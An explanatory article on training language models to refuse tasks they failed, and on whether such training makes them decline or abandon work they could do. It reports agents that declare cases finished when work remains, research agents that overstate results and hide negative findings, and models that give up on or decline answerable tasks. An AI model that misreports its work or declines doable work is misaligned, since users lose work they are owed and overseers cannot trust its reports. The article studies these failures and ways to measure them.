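# Training language models to answer "I can't" where they failed, and the risk that they stop trying

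## What does it mean to turn a failure into a refusal, and why do it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The models behind ChatGPT and similar assistants still often give a confident wrong answer, which researchers call a hallucination, when a question is beyond their knowledge or skill. One remedy is to train the model to reply "I don't know" or "I can't solve this". Developers need examples of that reply, and they can easily make them from the model's own failures. They take a failed attempt, replace its ending with such a reply, and train the model on the edited text. This practice, refusal relabelling, is meant to teach the model to admit its limits, but it may also teach the model to decline work it could have done.

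In a Countdown puzzle, the player combines a list of numbers, using each one once, to reach a target. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a model the numbers 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44 and the target 151. The model tried one combination after another and printed several under headings such as "Final Correct Expression", though none came to 151. Their training method keeps the reasoning from a failed attempt like this one but replaces the final answer with "Sorry, I cannot solve this problem. Here is how far I got:". The model then writes a short summary of what it tried, and the edited attempt goes into the training data alongside the original. After training on many such examples, the model answered the 151 puzzle with "Sorry, I can't solve this problem" and an account of its search.

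The puzzle does have a solution. The expression (65 + 90) + (44 − 8 × (52 + 37)) / (99 + 68) equals 155 − 668/167 = 155 − 4 = 151. The new reply is more honest than the false "Final Correct Expression", but it doesn't show whether the model could have found the answer on another try.

### How the training works

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: the prompt, the model's reasoning and actions, and the final answer. The policy is the model viewed as a rule for acting, which assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the text so far. Training changes the policy, and refusal relabelling can be part of that training in either of two ways.

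Supervised fine-tuning makes a model more likely to respond to a prompt with the text developers supply for it. If that text is "I don't know", the model also becomes more likely to say "I don't know" to similar questions, to a degree that nobody sets in advance.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more probable. For mathematics, code and puzzles, a program can grade the final answer. Guan and colleagues use a common version in which the model makes several attempts at the same question and training compares each reward with the group's average. If one attempt out of four is right and gets +1, while the other three are wrong and get −1, the average is −0.5. The right attempt is 1.5 above the average and becomes more probable, while the wrong ones are 0.5 below it and become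 less probable. A refusal with a reward of 0 would also be above that average, so training would make it more probable too. If all the attempts get the same reward, none is above or below the average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

### "I can't", "I won't" and "this cannot be done"

Abstention means declining to give an answer, for whatever reason. In a capability refusal, the model says "I can't solve this" because the task is beyond its knowledge or skill. In a safety refusal, it says "I won't help with this" because it judges the request harmful. "This cannot be done" is a claim about the task itself, true or false no matter who attempts it. Refusal relabelling teaches the model to produce capability refusals ("I can't").

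Different kinds of refusal are easy to mix up. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sorted refusals from public training datasets into 16 categories under two headings, "cannot" and "should not". The "cannot" heading covers quite different situations, including "Skills", where the model lacks the ability, "Invalid Premise", where the instruction makes no sense, and "Unknown Information", where nobody has the answer. A more capable model should need fewer "Skills" refusals, but it should still decline questions with unknown answers, such as how a future coin toss will land.

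The opening example from Guan and colleagues has the same ambiguity. It asks the model to make 0.3 from the numbers 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9. They write that the right response would have been "I cannot reach 0.3 with the given numbers", but (5 + 6 − 8) / (9 + 1) is 0.3. The sentence is fair as a report on the model's search, but a user could easily take it to mean that no solution exists, which is false.

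Wording alone does not always separate "can't" from "won't". In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the reasons given in the refusals. About 70% appealed to ethics, 6% to the model's own rules and only 1% to a lack of ability. So models seldom present a safety refusal as a capability refusal, at least when the request is plainly harmful. But another 23% gave no reason, and the word "cannot" does not reliably indicate inability. One refusal reprinted in the paper, from Claude Sonnet 3.7, contains the phrase "I cannot and will not".

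Knowledge-based and safety-based refusals also partly overlap inside the models. For each type, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, measured how a model's internal activity differs between a prompt it should refuse and a nearly identical prompt it should answer. The differences for the two types point largely the same way, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical directions. Each type also has a component of its own, mostly in the later layers. However, the knowledge prompts asked about fictional or non-existent things, which is closer to asking a question nobody could answer than to setting a hard puzzle the model fails, so the result may not carry over to the refusals that relabelling produces.

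### Why a model learns to guess

The reason to turn failures into refusals is that the usual way of scoring answers rewards guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this in general in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and call the proof trivial. Their survey of ten widely used benchmarks is more telling, since nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth may give a little.

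Developers choose models by such scores, so the scores shape what they build. The 1-or-0 rule also affects models more directly, because reinforcement learning with checkable answers normally uses it as the reward (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025, *Honesty over Accuracy*). A model trained this way never loses reward by guessing.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a company post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

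### When is an answer worth giving?

The standard repair is to charge for mistakes. Let a right answer earn +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, where λ is a penalty that the developer chooses. A model that is right with probability p is wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p).

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, that is, when p(1 + λ) > λ, or

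p > λ / (1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. With λ = 1 it is 1/2, so the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With λ = 4 it is 4/5. If the model would get a question right six times in ten, answering at λ = 1 scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so it should answer. At λ = 4, answering scores 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 on average, so it should abstain. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so the model has the old incentive to guess.

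Whoever trains the model chooses λ according to how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, and a λ of 100 puts the threshold at about 0.99. In their puzzle training, Guan and colleagues give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so their threshold is one half.

Applied to the SimpleQA figures, the penalty reverses the ranking. It also does something less welcome, as the points per 100 questions show:

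| | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | −51 | −276 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | −4 | −82 |
| A model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The more careful model now beats the guesser, but a program that answers "I don't know" to every question beats them both. Larger models had the same problem. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) stated the scoring rule in the question itself and tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero when they answered without an added consistency check, so they would have done better by saying "I don't know" every time.

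A model with good judgment would do better than one that never answers, since it would answer the questions above the threshold and decline the rest. But training may not produce such a model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that a scoring rule can be optimal in theory even when the usual training methods cannot reach it.

### Four outcomes, and the one to worry about

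Whether a refusal was a good one depends on what would have happened had the model tried. Guan and colleagues sample several answers to each question and count the question as solvable if more than half are right. Crossing that with what the model actually did gives four outcomes:

| | The model tried | The model declined |
|---|---|---|
| It could have solved the task | Justified attempt | **Underattempting** |
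| It could not have solved the task | Overconfidence | Justified refusal |

A model "could have solved" a question if it would get it right often enough to clear the answering threshold, so the line between the rows moves with λ. Declining the question above, which the model gets right six times in ten, is underattempting at λ = 1 but good judgment at λ = 4. Whether a model refuses too much therefore depends on how heavily we penalize wrong answers.

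Refusal relabelling is supposed to turn overconfidence into justified refusal, but a single failed trajectory doesn't show whether the model can solve the task. A model that solves a puzzle seven times in ten still fails the other three, and those failures can be relabelled "I can't" as easily as failures on a puzzle it never solves. Counting refusals doesn't help much either. Coverage, the share of tasks the model answers, drops by the same amount whether the model has stopped bluffing on tasks it can't solve or stopped trying tasks it can.

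The broader worry is that training a language model on many examples that end in "I can't" teaches it a general habit of giving up, even on tasks it could do. This worry is called learned helplessness, after experiments in which animals exposed to shocks they could not escape later failed to escape when they could.

### Making the model answer anyway

The forced-answer test checks directly for underattempting by making the model answer the questions it declined and counting how many it gets right. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports this test for models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 53.84% right on the questions it chose to answer. When forced to answer the questions it had declined, it got 10.94% right, so most of its refusals didn't lose a correct answer.

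However, the 11% is an average, so it could hide underattempting. The model may have had about a one-in-nine chance on every question it declined, in which case declining was right at any penalty of 1 or more. Or it may have been able to reliably solve one in nine of those questions and none of the rest. The only way to distinguish these cases is to force the model to attempt each question repeatedly.

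Training a model to refuse may also weaken its problem-solving or shorten its reasoning. The model will then do poorly when forced to answer the questions it refused, and its refusals will look more justified than they were. Comparing the refusals with the answers the model gave to the same questions before this training avoids the problem.

*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) applies that before-and-after comparison to a change of prompt, without training. The researchers showed 13 models a worked example of an unanswerable question, and the models then declined 272 answerable questions that they had previously answered. On a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the correct answer, their earlier answers to those questions averaged 0.701, compared with 0.745 for the questions they continued to answer, a gap small enough to be chance.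 About three quarters of the newly declined questions had earlier scored at least 0.5. The example made the models decline more often but did not detectably improve their choice of which questions to decline.

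## Do today's models try too much or give up too soon?

In most tests, today's models try too much. They carry on with tasks they have no means of completing, and they answer questions after a search finds nothing. There is much less evidence of models giving up on tasks they could do, partly because few tests measure this. None of the studies in this section trained models on relabelled failures, but the makers of commercial models don't publish their training data and may have used something similar.

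### Carrying on when the task is impossible

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, turned possible tasks into impossible ones. They started from four public collections of tasks for agents, which are models that act through software tools such as a flight-booking function. Three strong models attempted each task, and the researchers then removed the tools used in every successful run. A payment task, for example, lost its payment function. Human annotators checked 283 of the 1,036 resulting tasks and found that 94.7% of those were impossible with the remaining tools.

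Each model had instructions to check first whether it had the tools it needed and, if not, to reply "STOP" and say what was missing. The false-continue rate is the share of impossible tasks on which the model went ahead. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of the nine models, at 23.5%, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had the highest, at 73.9%. On simulated customer-service tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went ahead 99.1% of the time. Larger models were not reliably better, and the largest Llama 3.1 model went ahead more often than a version about a sixth of its size.

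The researchers checked by hand 100 cases where a model went ahead. In 91 of them, the model wrote a final answer without calling any of the required tools. Models rarely struggled for long with the wrong tools. The researchers suspect that models had memorised some answers from public test data. The instructions ruled out answering from memory, so these cases count as errors even where the answer was right.

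The study provides less evidence about the opposite mistake, giving up on a solvable task. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B were the best at stopping on impossible tasks, but they had the lowest success rates on the original, solvable ones, at 51.1% and 50.1%, compared with 56.5% to 59.6% for the other seven models. They may sometimes have given up too soon, or they may have tried and failed more often, and the success rate counts both as failures.

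This gap also affects the study's most impressive result. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of the impossible tasks. When it only drew up the plan and GPT-OSS-120B carried it out, the rate fell to 2.6%. However, Cheng and colleagues ran these pairs only on impossible tasks, where a planner that always replied "STOP" would have a perfect rate of zero. Their combined score for both kinds of task uses GPT-OSS-120B's success rate when working alone for the solvable ones, so it assumes that the planner never stopped a task that could be done.

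Models that plan for robots are even more compliant. For *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), Yeke, Temirel and colleagues showed several models photographs of real scenes with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. Some instructions are physically impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. Others mention an object that isn't there or don't specify which of several objects is meant. The models only had to write plans, which no robot carried out. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, holding back on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model built for robots, held back on 16.5%.

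The models did best when the object was missing, holding back 41.3% of the time on average. When several objects fitted the description, they held back only 2.6% of the time and usually picked one. Picking one is sometimes reasonable, since a person who asks for "the wooden block" may be happy with any of them. Giving GPT 5.4 models more room to reason made them hold back less often, which matches the results from AbstentionBench, an earlier test built on unanswerable questions.

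On a sample of 1,000 instructions that all called for abstaining, Gemini Robotics abstained 18.2% of the time with the standard prompt and 93.6% of the time when the prompt explained when to abstain and gave examples. The higher rate could reflect good judgment or a habit of declining everything. This test can't easily distinguish the two, because a model that always declined would score 100%.

### When the search finds nothing

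A model can fail a task because of its tools rather than its own ability. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran took a search index of 21 million passages and hid every passage that could answer any of 557 factual questions. An ordinary search tool would then return the closest irrelevant passages. Their tool could instead return a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information.

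The message worked well on smaller models. On one of the two question sets, Qwen3-8B abstained 15% of the time when it received irrelevant passages and 91% when it received the message. Its wrong answers fell from 79% to 7%. It could lose few correct answers by abstaining more, since it had been getting only 4% of these questions right.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 almost always answered anyway, abstaining on about 3% of the questions. They were right from memory on 39% of the questions and wrong on about 43%, though the automatic grading marked some acceptable answers as wrong. With a penalty of λ = 1, answering was therefore close to an even bet and not clearly a sign of the overconfidence seen in the robot planners, but with λ = 4 it was a bad bet.

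Search-R1, a smaller model trained to search, did worse, abstaining less than 1% of the time and giving wrong answers to about 94% of the questions. In 72% of those wrong attempts, its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned. Its training rewarded only answers that matched the correct one, which creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe.

Chandradevan and colleagues also told the models in advance to answer "unknown" if they had no supporting evidence, while the search tool still returned irrelevant passages. The percentages below are for the two strongest models on 257 of the questions. The remaining runs ended without an answer.

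| | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, no instruction | 0.4 | 41.6 | 52.9 |
| Opus 5.5, told to say "unknown" | 21.4 | 22.2 | 50.6 |
| Sonnet 5.5, no instruction | 0.8 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Sonnet 5.5, told to say "unknown" | 11.3 | 31.1 | 30.0 |

Opus 5.5 abstained 21 points more often, but its right answers fell by 19 points and its wrong answers by only about 2. Roughly nine in ten of the answers it gave up would have been right, which is enough to make answering worthwhile even at λ = 4. On the other 300 questions, its right answers fell by 12 points and its wrong answers by 6. Sonnet 5.5's wrong answers fell slightly more than its right answers on the first set and clearly more on the second.

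Opus was following its instructions, since it had no evidence for the answers it withheld. But it was underattempting relative to what it could have answered, and a single sentence in the prompt was enough to cause this.

### Stopping with work left to do

The largest body of evidence on early stopping comes from *BABA-Bench*, by Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026). Its 47 simulated cases are based on the real work of patient advocates, who help people get care. In one case, a patient's walker is broken beyond repair, and the agent has to find out which insurer pays, get a prescription and arrange delivery. The agent can take up to 150 actions per case, and a checking program has confirmed that each case can be completed within that limit.

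Fourteen models each attempted every case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs, and 1,053 of those runs left some required outcome unachieved. In 744 of these, the agent issued the "finish" command while work remained. Only 219 runs reached the limit on actions. Only 3% of the early finishes came before the agent had tried to change anything in the case.

At least some models were capable of the steps they left undone. Gemini 3.7 Flash used an average of 46 actions per case and ended all 87 of its incomplete runs before the limit. When the researchers gave it a route that they knew would work, the share of cases it completed without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5%. Unlike a forced-answer test, this gave the model the part it had found hardest, which was working out whom to contact and in what order. It is unknown how many more cases it would have completed if someone had only told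 it to keep going.

The 744 early finishes show that agents often stop too soon, but not how many gave up and how many thought the job was done. Reviewers read the summaries that agents wrote at the end of their runs. Of the 717 that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 were false. Another 34% of all summaries mixed finished and unfinished work. The results don't separate agents that said they were unable to continue. The agents also couldn't see the list of required outcomes, so some may have stopped because they didn't know there was more to do.

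Agents that do scientific research overclaim more often than they give up early. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight systems on 100 tasks drawn from published science and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. Stopping early and two related patterns together made up about 3% of all failures. In 78.1% of runs, the agent overstated its results and hid negative findings. In 82.5%, it noticed a serious flaw in its own work but reported the conclusion unchanged. An AI judge assigned these labels, and the researchers have less confidence in those for early stopping and ignored flaws than in most of the others. Even so, these agents seem to need more practice in admitting failure.

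One clear example of an agent giving up outright comes from *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gives agents flawed or incomplete requests, with and without the option of asking the user for clarification. In one task, the agent's first query to an online service returned nothing. When the agent couldn't ask the user questions, it moved on to the second part of the request and completed the task, but when it could, it asked none and chose an action called "give up and restart".

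Bao and colleagues suggest that being able to ask for help made the agent less likely to try to work around an ordinary error. If so, refusal training might have a similar effect, because it also gives the model an alternative to continuing. But the evidence is a single pair of runs, and two runs of the same model can differ by chance.

The wider results are inconclusive. On tasks that used online services, the option to ask often lowered success. The largest drop was from 51% to under 2%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on one type of flawed request. But the option also led agents to write malformed commands, and the study does not measure how much of the drop came from giving up. On database and operating-system tasks, where an agent can inspect the environment itself, the same option raised every model's average success on every type of flawed request.

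### Why over-refusal benchmarks don't help

Several well-known benchmarks test for "over-refusal", but they measure mistaken safety refusals, in which a model says "I won't" to a harmless request, rather than cases where it says "I can't" to a task it could do. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" An overcautious model may react to the word "kill" and refuse, although the question is about closing a computer program. Another 200 prompts are unsafe, so a model can't do well by complying with everything.

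Later benchmarks use the same idea on a larger scale. OR-Bench, from Cui and colleagues in 2024, has 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, including about 1,000 especially difficult ones. It also has 600 prompts that are actually harmful. FalseReject, from 2025, covers 44 categories of requests that sound dangerous.

A good score on these tests means that a model rarely mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one. The tests don't measure underattempting, because their safe prompts are mostly easy to answer and responses are graded on whether the model complied, regardless of the quality of its answer. A model could get a perfect XSTest score by answering all 250 safe prompts and refusing all 200 unsafe ones, and still say "I can't solve this" to every difficult mathematics problem.

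A model that refuses a harmless request, such as explaining how to kill a Python process, might still attempt every puzzle it receives. Training that increases one type of refusal could also increase the other, since Son and colleagues found that the two overlap inside models. If both increased, XSTest would show only the change in safety refusals. A test for whether a model has stopped attempting hard problems has to include hard problems that the model can solve.

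### Scores that reward doing nothing

Even with the right problems, a badly chosen score can hide that a model gives up too soon. One common approach gives 1 point for a right answer, half a point for a refusal and nothing for a wrong answer, so a model that refuses everything scores 0.5. Qwen3-8B scored 0.497 by this rule on a set of Sudoku puzzles before any refusal training. If training had led it to refuse every puzzle, its score would have risen slightly.

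The half-credit rule is the λ = 1 penalty on a different scale, with the same threshold for answering. Doing nothing earns 0 under the penalty but 0.5 under the half-credit rule, which looks like half marks.

A second measure is the share of a model's unsolved tasks that ended in something other than a refusal. It is meant to show how often a model presents a failure as a success. Lower is better, so a model that refuses every task gets the best possible score, zero.

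This measure can also improve when a model gets worse. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, so half of its 40 failures are wrong answers. If it then starts declining 40 of the questions it used to get right, it has 80 failures, and only a quarter of them are wrong answers. The model appears twice as honest, but it still gives 20 wrong answers and now gives only 20 right ones.

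The Truthful Helpfulness Score, which Runchuan Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids the worst of this by comparing a model with its earlier self. Let C₀ and W₀ be the shares of questions that the model got right and wrong before refusal training, and C and W the shares afterwards. The score is

C − W × (C₀ / W₀).

The original model scores zero, because C₀ − W₀ × (C₀ / W₀) = 0. A model that refuses everything also scores zero, and a model that gets everything right scores 1. If the original model starts refusing questions at random, its score stays at zero, because the numbers of right and wrong answers fall in the same proportion. The score rises above zero only if the model's ratio of right to wrong answers is higher than the original model's.

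The SimpleQA results of OpenAI's two models show how much the choice of measure matters. The table treats o4-mini as the "before" model only for illustration, since gpt-5-thinking-mini is not a retrained version of it.

| | Half credit for refusals | Share of failures that were not refusals | Truthful Helpfulness Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.245 | 0.99 | 0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
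| A model that always abstains | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The model that always abstains ranks highest on the first two measures. On the Truthful Helpfulness Score, gpt-5-thinking-mini ranks first and the other two models score zero.

The formula has weaknesses of its own. It is the usual penalty for wrong answers with λ set to C₀ / W₀, so the penalty depends on the original model's accuracy when it should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. Starting from o4-mini, λ is 24/75, or 0.32, which is a mild penalty, but starting from a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong, it is 9. Scores for models with different starting points are therefore not comparable.

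A model can also get a positive score while giving far fewer right answers than before. If o4-mini went from 24 right and 75 wrong to 12 right and 5 wrong, and declined the other 83, it would score about 0.10 despite losing half of its right answers.

No single score covers all this, so a sound report gives four figures: the shares of tasks the model got right, got wrong and declined, and its accuracy on the declined tasks when made to answer. The last figure matters because the first three can be identical for very different models. Suppose two models each get 22 questions right, get 26 wrong and decline 52. When forced to answer the questions they declined, one gets 2 right and the other gets 45. The first model was declining questions it mostly couldn't answer, while the second was declining about two thirds of the questions it could get right.

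The equivalent test for an agent is to remove the option of stopping and let it work until it runs out of actions. Applying this test to the 744 BABA-Bench runs that ended early would show how many the agents could have finished.

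## How does this differ from ordinary hindsight relabelling, and when is the new label false?

Hindsight relabelling, the older technique, keeps a failed attempt but changes the goal, so that the attempt counts as a success at whatever it did achieve. Refusal relabelling is sometimes also described as "hindsight" (one reinforcement-learning version is called "Hindsight Refusal Augmentation"), but it keeps the goal and replaces the answer with a refusal, which makes its labels much harder to get right.

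### Changing the goal

The best-known version of hindsight relabelling comes from robotics. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. An ordinary learning algorithm learns little from this except that the shot failed. But the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, and that is also worth learning.

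The method needs an agent that receives its goal as part of its input. It has four steps:

1. The agent receives a goal g and acts. A program stores each move, with the state before and after it, the goal and the reward.
2. The program picks a goal g′ that the attempt did reach, such as its final state, and copies the stored moves with g′ in place of g.
3. It recalculates the reward in each copy as if g′ had been the goal all along.
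4. It trains the agent on a mixture of the originals and the copies.

Suppose an agent starts from the digits 000 and has to reach 111 by flipping one digit at a time. A move earns 0 if it reaches the goal and −1 if it doesn't. The agent makes three moves and ends at 010:

| Move | Digits afterwards | Reward with goal 111 | Reward with goal 010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the first digit | 100 | −1 | −1 |
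| Flip the second digit | 110 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip the first digit | 010 | −1 | 0 |

With the original goal, every move earns the same reward, so the agent can't tell a good move from a bad one. The new goal gives the last move a higher reward, so the agent learns that flipping the first digit turns 110 into 010. Over many attempts it learns what every flip does, and it can then reach targets it never hit by chance.

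An agent would soon find a target of three binary digits by chance, even without relabelling, but 40 digits have about a trillion combinations. In experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues, a standard algorithm solved the problem for up to 13 digits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. A simulated robot arm learned to push a box, slide a puck and pick up an object almost perfectly with relabelling, and learned none of these tasks without it.

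The researchers also tried rewarding the arm for moving the object towards the target and penalising it for moving the object away. It learned none of the tasks, and in some runs it learned not to touch the box. They suggest that the penalty discouraged the arm from exploring. This is an early case of a machine that stopped trying because mistakes were penalised. Hindsight relabelling works against this by rewarding something that a failed attempt did achieve.

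Changing the goal afterwards is legitimate because the goal affects which action the agent takes but not what that action does. Flipping the first digit of 110 gives 010 whatever the agent was aiming for. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) points out that the method needs a way to work out which goal an attempt achieved. This is easy when the goal is a string of digits or the position of a box, but when the task is described in words, a person or a model has to write the new description and may get it wrong.

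### From robot arms to language agents

In arithmetic, a program can still relabel failures. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that changes the target number in the prompt to the number the model reached when the model misses the target. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) uses a similar approach for instructions with several requirements. It deletes the requirements an answer failed to meet and rewards the answer for meeting the rest.

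Agents that use websites and software tools need a more elaborate procedure. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) first discards failed attempts that contain serious reasoning errors or nothing worth reusing. For the rest, one model summarises what the agent achieved and writes a new request that the attempt would have satisfied. A second model, from a different developer, checks the new request against the record of the attempt. In most cases, the request and attempt enter the training data only if both models are confident that they match.

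Ding tested this on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved 17.8% of new tasks after training on successful attempts alone and 26.5% after training on relabelled failures as well. Across four models and two benchmarks, the gains ranged from 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Human annotators judged 97.1% of a sample of the new WebArena labels valid, compared with 94.1% when only one model checked the labels.

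One of the paper's examples shows how an error can get through. A user wanted a list of their open issues on a software project, limited to issues that had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered them down to 8 recent ones and reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found". The new request was for all the user's open issues, and both models accepted it because the agent had retrieved all 11. But the agent's final summary mentions only 8, so the training example ends with a wrong answer to the new request. Anyone who reads the record of the attempt can find this mistake.

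When Ding paired the failed attempts with random requests, Qwen2.5-7B solved 20.4% of the new tasks. This was well below the 26.5% it solved with accurate labels but above the 17.8% it solved after training on successes alone, so some of the gain may have come from more practice with websites.

The accuracy of the new label mattered much more for robots that follow written instructions. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, had a model watch videos of failed attempts and either describe what the robot did or answer that nothing meaningful had happened. If the robot was supposed to put a green container in a bowl but put a roll of tape there, the new instruction became "put the tape in the bowl". The model then scored every attempt in the same group against the new instruction, giving unclear cases a middle score.

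This lets the robot learn even from a group in which every attempt failed. In simulation, the method matched the final performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with about a fifth as many attempts. On a physical robot, success at the container task rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% without relabelling. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions between groups of attempts in a simulated microwave-closing task and changed nothing else, success fell from 94% to 0%.

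In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) add a further check by having the agent attempt the rewritten task. Their system collects lessons from its attempts in notes the agent can look up later, without retraining the model. The whole system, of which relabelling was only one part, raised success rates by about 4 to 8 points.

The agent passed the rewritten task in only about half of the cases, even though another model had written the task to match what the agent had just done. Some of the descriptions may have been wrong, or the agent may have failed to repeat something it had done once. One success or failure isn't enough to show whether an agent has an ability.

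### Changing the answer instead

In the Countdown puzzle with the target 151, a model might try 99 + 68 − 52 + 37 − 65 + 8 + 90 − 44, which equals 141. Hindsight relabelling would change the target to 141. The calculation would then be a correct solution, and anyone could confirm it by doing the arithmetic.

Refusal relabelling would keep the target at 151 and change the answer to "I can't solve this". A calculator can't confirm that statement, because it depends on how the model would do on other attempts. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) likewise notes that a model may fail a hard test question once but still be able to solve it with more tries.

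A weaker claim, such as "I didn't find a solution", would be true after every failed attempt, but it might not change what the model learns. Training would still reward ending an attempt by admitting failure, and the model could start doing so earlier or on easier puzzles.

Ding tried something similar by starting each failed attempt with a notice that it had failed. The notices were true, but they raised success by less than one point compared with training on the same failures without them. The experiment didn't measure whether the models became more likely to decline.

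Hindsight relabelling can't replace refusal relabelling, because it doesn't teach the model what to say about the original task. In another of Ding's examples, a user asked for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that was open late on Sundays and had vegan menus. No such restaurant existed, so the new request was for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu. An agent trained on this practises finding restaurants, but not telling a user that the restaurant they want doesn't exist.

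### How many "can't" labels are false?

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the formula that *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses to study repeated attempts.

In a hypothetical set of 300 tasks, the model solves 100 tasks 90% of the time, 100 tasks 30% of the time, and the other 100 never. The table shows how many "I can't" labels each group would receive on average under three rules.

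| When developers write "I can't" | Solved 90% of the time | Solved 30% of the time | Never solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one failed attempt | 10 | 70 | 100 | 180 |
| After eight failures out of eight | 0 | 6 | 100 | 106 |
| After at most four successes out of eight | under 1 | 94 | 100 | 195 |

If "I can't solve this" means the model could never solve the task, 80 of the 180 labels (44%) from single attempts are false. Requiring eight failures before applying the label cuts this to about 6 of 106.

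But "I can't" could also mean that the model is more likely to be wrong than right, which is the meaning that matters at λ = 1. The label is then correct for a task the model solves 30% of the time, and only 10 of the 180 labels from single attempts (about 6%) are false.

The eight-failure rule now produces almost no false labels, but it leaves 94 of the tasks with a 30% success rate unlabelled, although the model should decline them. The rule in the last row, which matches Guan and colleagues' test of whether a question is solvable, works well for this meaning of "can't", but under the stricter meaning 94 or 95 of its 195 labels are false.

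With a lower penalty of λ = 0.25, the answering threshold drops to 0.2. A 30% success rate is above that threshold, so the 70 single-attempt labels on tasks with that rate are bad advice again. Developers therefore have to decide what "I can't" means before they can count the false labels.

### Eight attempts may not be enough

Repeated attempts work well for identifying tasks that the model usually solves, but much less well for those it solves occasionally. If the model solves a task 10% of the time, it will fail eight attempts in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. Bringing this below 5% would take 29 attempts, or 299 if the success rate were 1%.

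*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds that some benchmark problems have such low success rates that they take very many attempts to solve. After eight failures, we can't tell these problems from ones the model will never solve. The difference matters little if "can't" means "more likely wrong than right", but it matters for tasks where a checker can pick out one good answer from many attempts.

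The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) notes that repeated samples can be correlated, and eight correlated attempts provide less information than eight independent ones. For example, if every attempt depends on the same faulty tool, eight failures may show little more than one would.

Running a model several times on each task shows how many tasks it solves only sometimes. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran a coding agent based on a small Gemma 4 model eight times on each of 128 tasks. *Bank-World* (2026) did the same with larger models on 25 simulated banking tasks and counted only the attempts that passed in full.

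| Model | Tasks | Solved in none of 8 runs | Solved in 1 to 7 | Solved in all 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, coding | 128 | 83 | 35 | 10 |
| Gemini, banking | 25 | 6 | 19 | 0 |
| Opus, banking | 25 | 8 | 11 | 6 |
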